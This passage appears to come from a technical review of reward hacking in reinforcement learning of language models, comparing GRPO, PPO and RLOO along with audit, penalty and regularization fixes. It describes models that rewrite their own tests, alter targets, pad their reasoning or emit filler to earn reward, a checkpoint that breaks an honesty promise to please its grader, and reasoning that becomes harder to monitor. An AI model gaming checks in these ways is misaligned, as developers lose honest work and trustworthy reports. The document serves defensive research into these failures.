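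Tian and colleagues derive formulas for the case where one suspicious response earns a reward and all others earn 0. The table applies these formulas to a group of eight responses in which the suspicious one has a reliability of 0.1. It uses the population standard deviation, which gives an uncorrected advantage of 2.65. The sample standard deviation would give 2.47.

| Method | Suspicious response | Each other response |
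|---|---|---|
| No correction | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Weight applied after normalization | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation, then the weight | +0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 in size | at most 0.014 in size |

Applying the weight after computing the advantages leaves the seven other responses with their full penalty. Weighting the mean and standard deviation reduces that penalty, but it also shrinks the standard deviation, which restores much of the suspicious response's advantage.

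The experiments support the method less clearly than the algebra does. In one, the training system passed the policy's token IDs unconverted to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the reward model scored a different text from the one the policy had written. Ordinary GRPO raised this faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses grew to the limit of 2,048 tokens. STAR-GRPO trained on the score of the correctly converted text and raised it from 3.1 to 4.9, but training on that score removes the incentive for the exploit whatever the weights are. Average reliability also stayed above 0.98, so the weights rarely mattered.

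The other experiment is more informative because both methods optimized the same proxy. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO took its anchor from a second model that did not use the list. A third model served only as an independent judge.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
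| Criteria credited by the proxy but not by the judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

A lower proxy score with a higher independent score is what we would expect from less reward hacking. But GRPO never used the anchor, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from correcting the baseline and how much from simply having a second evaluation.

#### Why a penalty must come before normalization

Wu and Tang reduce the rewards of suspicious responses instead of weighting them. They built pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether the speaker takes a shortcut, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activations. Responses whose activations point further in this direction get a higher shortcut score. The score z is measured in standard deviations from the group's average, and only responses with a positive z receive a penalty. With a strength α, the new reward is one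 of

- R − αz (additive)
- R × (1 − α s(z)) (multiplicative), where the logistic function s(z) lies between 0.5 and 1

GRPO then computes the mean and standard deviation from the new rewards. Wu and Tang call this order essential because the group's statistics would otherwise still reflect the exploit's full reward.

Applying the penalty before normalization is not enough, because normalization can still cancel it. In their setting, an exploit earns 3.5 and a failed program that compiles earns 0.5. If a penalty lowers every exploit in a group to 0.94 and all other responses score 0.5, the exploits still score highest, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives them the same advantages as before. The penalty reverses the direction of the update only if it lowers the exploits' scores below those of the failures.

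This arithmetic fits the results well. Without any penalty, Phi-4-mini's exploit rate was 99.9%. For an exploit one standard deviation above the group's average shortcut score, the multiplicative penalty lowers the reward to 0.94 at α = 1 and to −1.62 at α = 2. The exploit rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. The additive penalty at α = 2 lowers the same reward only to 1.5, which is still above the reward for a failure, and the exploit rate was 64.8%.

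Accuracy also recovered. When tested without access to the test function, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems after training with no penalty and 12.0% after training with the multiplicative penalty. A model that never had access during training solved 15.2%. The multiplicative penalty also reduced exploits from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

One weakness is that z only compares responses within a group. If every response in a group is an exploit, those with below-average shortcut scores are not penalized, and the update reinforces them.

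### Spending a limited number of checks

A more thorough check, or audit, can often tell exploits from honest successes but takes too many resources to run on every response. Li and colleagues studied how to use a limited number of audits in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, where a response could define its own test function, and Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code, where a response could change the target number. Both models already produced exploits in about a quarter of their responses when this training began.

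Let a be the reward for passing the check and b the reward for failing it. Li and colleagues give an exploit caught by the audit a reward of 2b − a, instead of treating it like any other failure and giving it b. If every passing response in a group is a caught exploit, a reward of b would make all the rewards equal and every advantage zero, so the audit would stop reinforcing the exploit but would not discourage it. The reward 2b − a is as far below b as a is above it, so it reverses the sign of every advantage in such a group. With a = 1 and b = 0, a lone exploit in a group of eight gets a reward of −1, which changes its advantage from +2.47 to −2.47 and gives each of the seven failures an advantage of +0.35.

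Audits also have a larger effect in groups with few passing responses. Reversing an exploit changes its advantage by 4.95 if it is the only pass among eight responses, but by 1.87 if it is one of four passes. The researchers' method therefore audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. They prove that this minimizes the total advantage on exploits among methods that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that an audit's value does not increase with the number of passes.

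The table shows single LeetCode runs, with 16 groups of 16 responses per step. The rewards for passing and failing were 3.5 and 0.5.

| Groups audited per step | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last ten steps | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| 8 at random | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
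| All | 0.5 | 3.1% | 5,161 |

Auditing the right groups helped only when combined with the reflected penalty, and the penalty was not enough by itself. In three later runs that audited everything but gave caught exploits a reward of 0.5, the final exploit rate ranged from 1.4% to 21.1%. In three runs that used the −2.5 penalty and audited a third of the passing responses, exploits almost disappeared when the groups with the fewest passes were audited first, but made up 36% to 52% of responses when the audit order was random.

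#### When auditing a whole group helps

With centred advantages, the expected update depends only on how likely each exploit is to be caught and what reward it then gets. Auditing whole groups instead of scattered responses changes only the noise in the update. This no longer holds when advantages are also divided by the group's standard deviation, because one very low reward changes the scale for the entire group.

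Li and colleagues give the example of a group of four exploits and four failures in Countdown-Code. If an audit catches one exploit and assigns it a reward of −5.94, its advantage is −2.42, close to the lowest possible value of −2.47. The three uncaught exploits still get +0.59 each. As the penalty on the caught exploit grows, its advantage approaches −2.47, and the advantage of every other response, including the uncaught exploits, approaches about +0.35.

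Whether it is better to audit whole groups or scatter audits across groups depends on the penalty for a caught exploit. In a calculated example with eight exploits among 16 responses, whole-group audits leave exploits with less advantage if a caught exploit gets a reward of 0, while scattered audits leave them with less if it gets −11.5. A harsh penalty also reduces the advantages of uncaught exploits in the same group, so scattering audits extends this effect to more groups. In LeetCode training with a reward of −11.5, scattered audits lowered the average exploit rate by 29 points more than audits of randomly chosen whole groups, in both runs. With a reward of 0, three runs showed no clear difference.

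#### Noise and other limits

The sign of the total advantage on exploits at the start of a run correctly predicted whether training would suppress them in 33 of 39 runs. Noise also matters. In Countdown-Code, one method audited random groups and scaled up the corrections so that its expected update matched that of a full audit. It suppressed exploits, as did auditing the groups with the fewest passes first, but its solve rate on test problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower. An actual full audit came within about two points of the fewest-passes-first method, so the randomness of the scaled-up corrections probably caused most of the loss.

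Moya and colleagues instead use audits to estimate which change to the weights would make caught exploits less likely. They remove the part of that change that would affect the average reward and add the rest to GRPO's update. On the digit task, this raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when every accepted response was audited, and to 95.2% when a quarter were. Li and colleagues had to adapt the method for Countdown-Code because the original rule ruined the policy within one step, so their result is not a clean test of the original method. With the adapted version, exploits rose to 64.8% of responses. Without the step that protects the average reward, the figure was 15.2%. Li and colleagues point out that the method leaves the exploit's reward in place, so every GRPO step still reinforces it.

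All these audits assume the thorough check is reliable. Li and colleagues ran their experiments for only 40 steps, on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

### Honest tokens in exploiting responses

A response may contain hundreds of tokens of honest work on a problem before the tokens that rewrite the tests. If it is the only exploit in a group of eight, uniform credit assigns its advantage of 2.47 to the honest tokens too. As with filler, this credit averages out if the same honest work appears equally often in responses that fail.

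The credit that honest work receives when an exploit follows it does not average out if the honest work makes the exploit more likely. Suppose the model begins with a genuine attempt half the time, and no attempt succeeds honestly. It exploits the tests in 30% of cases after an attempt and in 10% otherwise. The average reward is 0.2, so the attempt gets an average credit of +0.1 and skipping it gets −0.1. A perfect critic would assign the same credit, because the attempt does raise the expected proxy reward, so more precise credit assignment cannot correct this under the same proxy.

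A correct solution can also reinforce exploit code in the same response. In the unaudited LeetCode run, 98.3% of responses in the last ten steps defined their own tests. Only 53.4% counted as exploits, while another 37.0% contained a correct solution and did not need the fake tests. Those correct responses earned the full reward, so nothing discouraged the extra code. When Li and colleagues audited every passing response but treated exploits like ordinary failures, up to 43.0% of responses still defined their own tests. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12% did.

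The same problem affects reasoning in general. *PAPO* (2026) points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get identical advantages if both reach the correct answer.

### From the output to the reasoning before it

Many models write out their reasoning before a final output, and people can read that reasoning for signs of reward hacking. A penalty based only on the final output still changes the reasoning, because uniform credit assignment gives every token in the response the same negative advantage.

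Reasoning that is equally common before penalized and unpenalized outputs is unaffected on average. But if the penalty applies to 80% of outputs that follow an openly stated plan to cheat and 50% of those that follow vaguer reasoning, the open plan has a lower expected reward. Training then makes the open plan less likely, even though the penalty is based only on the output. This could mean fewer exploits, or the same exploits with less revealing reasoning. A critic would not remove the effect, because its predicted reward would also be lower after the open plan.

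*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even if the reward is not computed from it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says reasoning can also become harder to monitor when rewards fail to capture the intended task.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that ordinary training does not necessarily preserve information that only a monitor uses. It adds a training objective that encourages the model to keep as much information as possible about the output in its reasoning. This substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including models trained under direct pressure from a monitor. The objective uses no monitor feedback, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

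## Reward hacking under PPO, RLOO and GRPO compared

Most of the exploits described so far arose under GRPO, so it is unclear whether another algorithm would have avoided them. Testing this requires keeping the reward fixed and changing only the algorithm. Few researchers have done this, and none of the experiments below rules out every other explanation for the differences between algorithms.

### What a fair comparison has to match

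An algorithm that learns slowly will have hacked less at any given step because its policy has moved less. Researchers therefore often plot true quality against the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Suppose quality follows the same curve under two algorithms, peaking at a divergence of 10 and then declining. If one algorithm has reached 10 after 1,000 steps and the other has reached 30, the second looks more prone to hacking, although stopping it earlier would have given an equally good policy. Using the same KL coefficient does not solve this problem, because PPO, RLOO and GRPO apply the penalty in different places.

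The number of responses and the tuning matter for the same reason. A learning rate that suits one algorithm may be too high for another and cause a collapse that has little to do with the reward.

The runs should also start from the same policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined GRPO training with a language model as the judge and found that the loophole a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy already produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Together, these two rates identified the first loophole in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone identified it in only six.

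### PPO, A2C and GRPO with the same reward models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained each of four base models with PPO, GRPO and A2C on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic but does not clip its updates. All three algorithms optimized the score of a learned reward model. They measured true quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's response to one from the model before reinforcement learning.

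| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Reward rises while win rate slowly falls | Same, then collapse to a 40% win rate | Stable, with a mild late divergence |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse to 0% | Reward rises without better quality, then collapse to 0% | Mild late hacking |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | No clear hacking | Reward rises while win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
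| Qwen3-4B-Base | No clear hacking | No clear hacking, little improvement | No sustained hacking, 84% win rate at the end |

The algorithms with a critic failed more dramatically, but part of that failure was not reward hacking, because the proxy reward fell along with the win rate when they collapsed. GRPO was also vulnerable to the earlier phase, in which the reward rose but quality did not. On Llama, GRPO hacked the reward steadily, while A2C did not.

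Differences in tuning could explain some of this pattern. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's and twenty times A2C's. The settings were closest on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and the same share of the prompts, although GRPO still sampled five responses per prompt and PPO sampled one. In that comparison, PPO collapsed and GRPO declined only mildly.

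Fu and colleagues measured response length only for PPO, in a separate experiment with Gemma2-2B and another preference dataset. After one epoch, PPO's responses were more than twice as long as the starting model's and won only 0.4% of comparisons against them. One response was a meaningless string of aerospace terms. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, the PPO model described the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

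#### Limiting the reward

Fu and colleagues attribute the collapses to the critic. A reward model's score has no upper limit, so as the policy finds higher-scoring text, the critic has to predict larger and more variable numbers. Its errors then feed into the advantages. Their method, PAR, replaces the score r with

sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model. Raising r from r_ref to r_ref + 1 adds 0.23 to this reward, but raising it from r_ref + 5 to r_ref + 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore has little reason to pursue extreme scores.

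With PAR, neither PPO nor A2C collapsed on any of the four models, and the critic's loss was more stable. PAR helped GRPO less. On Llama, GRPO's win rate still fell, to 62% with PAR compared with 52% without it. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since GRPO has no critic to stabilize. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have undone part of PAR's limit on rewards, because it discards the size of the reward differences within a group. Their PPO code also normalizes advantages, over a batch, so this is at most part of the reason PAR helped GRPO less.

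The result does not show that every critic is harmful. Fu and colleagues initialized their critic from the reward model, trained it alongside the policy from the first step, and set PPO's λ to 0.95. The same choices had made PPO collapse in Yuan and colleagues' long-reasoning experiments, even with a bounded reward. No one has repeated the comparison with a pretrained critic and the later rules for setting λ.

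### What a critic changes when an exploit spreads

In theory, a critic and a group baseline respond to an exploit in much the same way. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, all other responses earn 0, and the policy uses the exploit with probability q. An exact critic predicts q at the prompt, so the exploit's total credit is 1 − q. The leave-one-out baseline also equals q on average, so under both methods the exploit's advantage shrinks as the exploit becomes more common. The same happens in GRPO, although dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantage of rare exploits.

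The exploit's shrinking advantage slows its spread but never reverses it, because the advantage stays positive until every response uses the exploit. A response that attempts the task without the exploit and fails gets an advantage of −q under an exact critic or RLOO, so its penalty grows as the exploit spreads.

A trained critic lags behind the policy because it learns from earlier batches, whereas a group baseline has no such delay because it is computed from the current policy's own responses. If exploits jump from 10% to 60% of responses while the critic still predicts 0.1, each exploit gets an advantage of +0.9 instead of +0.4. Like any critic error, this affects only the gradient's noise at λ = 1 but can bias the gradient at lower values.

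A critic can also locate the exploit. Suppose a model works on a program for 300 tokens and then, with probability 0.2, begins to rewrite the tests, which always earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 1 honestly with probability 0.1. The value before that choice is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. At λ = 0, an exact critic gives +0.72 to the token that begins the rewriting and zero to the 300 tokens before it, provided they did not affect the choice. With 0.28 as the baseline, uniform credit gives +0.72 to every token of the response.

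Both kinds of credit have the same expected gradient, so the critic does not push the policy harder toward the exploit on average. It reduces noise in the gradient, which lets the policy learn any rewarded method, including the exploit, from fewer responses. If an audit later penalizes the exploit, the critic would also assign the penalty to the token responsible.

Whether real critics do this is unknown. Ordinary PPO critics were poor at telling reasoning steps apart, but rewriting a test file may be easier to recognize than a subtle algebra mistake, because it looks distinctive and nearly always leads to reward. None of the comparisons here checked a critic's predictions around an exploit.

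### RLOO and GRPO with an easy exploit

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on a reward designed to be exploited. Qwen3-VL models answered questions about images, including some questions they should have refused. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, a response with similar wording earned 1, and anything else earned −1. Responses also lost half a point for every five words beyond the fifteenth. A much larger model judged whether each response was reward hacking.

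GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across the three model sizes, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion. With the smallest model, RLOO reached a high proxy reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, and that developers should avoid RLOO.

The experiment doesn't support such general advice. The three algorithms trained for the same number of steps, and the paper does not report how far each policy moved, so GRPO may have hacked less because it had learned less. The paper also doesn't count correct refusals as hacking, so a policy that always gave the rewarded sentence would have a hacking rate equal to the share of harmless questions, not 100%. RLOO's rate could be nearly constant because it had reached that ceiling at every size.

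The scale of the reward also favoured GRPO. Suppose one of eight responses earns 5 and the others earn −1. RLOO gives the first an advantage of +6, and GRPO gives it +2.47. Both algorithms used a KL coefficient of 0.04, so the reward had about 2.4 times as much weight relative to the penalty in RLOO as in GRPO, ignoring differences in where they apply the penalty. If every reward were a tenth as large, RLOO's advantage would fall to 0.6 while GRPO's would stay at 2.47, and the ranking could reverse.

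The explanation for DAPO's improvement is doubtful too. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but their listed settings give a single limit of 0.2. If they used that value for both limits, their DAPO differed from GRPO mainly in how it added up token losses.

#### With and without the standard deviation

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner test. After simulating hasty and careful answers, they ran experiments on language models, which earned one reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly and an equal one for using fewer than 200 tokens. They trained with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the sum of these rewards, using the same starting models, data and budget for both. Dr. GRPO's advantage is RLOO's times (G − 1)/G, so this is close to a comparison of GRPO with RLOO.

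The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average length in tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, solved | Length | Qwen3-4B, solved | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 479 | 7.6 | 497 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.1 | 328 | 63.4 | 310 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 13.8 | 9 | 22.0 | 9 |
| Dr. GRPO, both rewards | 17.4 | 29 | 21.2 | 9 |

Models trained with either algorithm stopped reasoning and guessed. When the second reward was for a negative final answer, at least 99.9% of answers were negative under either algorithm, and the models solved between 2.6% and 4.1% of problems. With a reward for fast programs, correctness again fell as speed rose under both algorithms.

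Weighting correctness and brevity equally may hide a difference between GRPO and RLOO. If no response in a group of eight is correct and only one earns the brevity bonus, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.47 regardless of the bonus's size. RLOO gives it an advantage equal to the bonus, so reducing the bonus weakens the incentive. Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity with GRPO, and the models still solved only 20.2% and 21.3% of problems. They did not run Dr. GRPO with those weights, where it should differ most from GRPO.

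*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models with RLOO in its main experiments and repeated one experiment with GRPO, where the model exploited the same loophole. This shows that both algorithms are vulnerable to reward hacking but doesn't measure which leads to more of it.

### How rewards for steps create new exploits

An outcome reward can only be exploited through the finished response. A process reward model scores every step, so the policy has more scores to exploit, and the result depends on how the algorithm combines them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining them. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The paper's method gives the lowest reward in the response to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gives later steps zero.

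Their example is a wrong solution whose first three steps only plan the work. The table shows each step's credit before any baseline is subtracted. The last column uses the exact minimum, which their training approximates with a smooth formula.

| Step | Reward | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
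| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum reinforces the planning and discourages most of the solution. A response that stopped after step 3 would earn 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, and twelve planning steps worth 0.9 each would earn 10.8. With the minimum, those twelve steps would earn 0.9, so padding brings no gain. Replacing the sum with the minimum changes the total reward that training maximizes, not just how the algorithm divides it among tokens.

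With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum collapsed at step 25 as the model learned to plan without solving. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training on the minimum raised the score to 49.3%. But around step 270, the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the process reward jumped while the number of correct answers dropped sharply.

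The minimum allows this exploit, because stopping after step 3 in the example would earn 0.75 instead of −0.70. The reward model makes it easier, because its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which also raised the best score to 53.3%.

The baseline can itself cause reward hacking. One version subtracted the other responses' average step reward at every step. If that average is 0.2, a response with a total reward of 1 is left with 0.8 if it has one step and 0 if it has five. The model learned to write its whole answer as one very long step. This baseline causes bias because the number of remaining steps, and therefore the total subtracted, depends on what the model writes next. Length normalization causes bias for a similar reason.

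Cheng and colleagues also compared advantage estimators while training Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum of the step rewards and the answer reward. RLOO, GRPO and a critic with GAE performed similarly for the first 150 steps. The critic learned slightly more slowly, was slightly more stable in the last 50 steps, and added about 30% to the time for the forward and backward passes. In these experiments, changing how the step rewards were combined had a much larger effect than changing the estimator, but the estimators were compared using a reward that had already removed the worst exploits.

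### Gradient regularization instead of a KL penalty

Developers can also keep the estimator and change what restrains it. A KL penalty limits useful learning as well as hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalize the squared length of the policy gradient:

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that many exploits lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to the policy loses most of the gain, while good behaviour tends to lie on broader ones. The method estimates the penalty's gradient by computing the policy gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing it again on the same responses, and taking the difference. In one setup, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses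 took 7.4 seconds.

All runs used Dr. GRPO's advantages, and the researchers tuned the strength of each method in the preference experiments. The first column below shows the percentage of the time GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a response over a reference text, and the others show percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the correct answer.

| Method | Preferences, 3B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Rule-based checker, 0.5B | Rule-based checker, 1.5B |
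|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without regularization, the models added extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which sharply raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. The gradient grew as this hacking began. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage for the larger model, but with the rule-based checker, where hacking was less of a problem, it made the smaller model eight points worse. Gradient regularization did better in every column.

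The method's theory is weaker than its results. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar actions, and neither assumption fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an exploit on a broad reward peak. The reward for negative answers may be an example, because a negative answer receives it however the rest of the response is worded.

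### What changes over a training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on documents that made opposite claims about the grader. In one test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

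More training therefore made this model more sensitive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues did not compare algorithms, so the result cannot show whether a critic or a group baseline encourages this tendency. It is another reason to match the amount of training across algorithms. Counting exploits on the training tasks may also not be enough, because two policies with equal counts could respond differently to a new grader.

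Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applying it to runs that differ only in their estimator could separate the estimator's effect on an exploit from the reward's.
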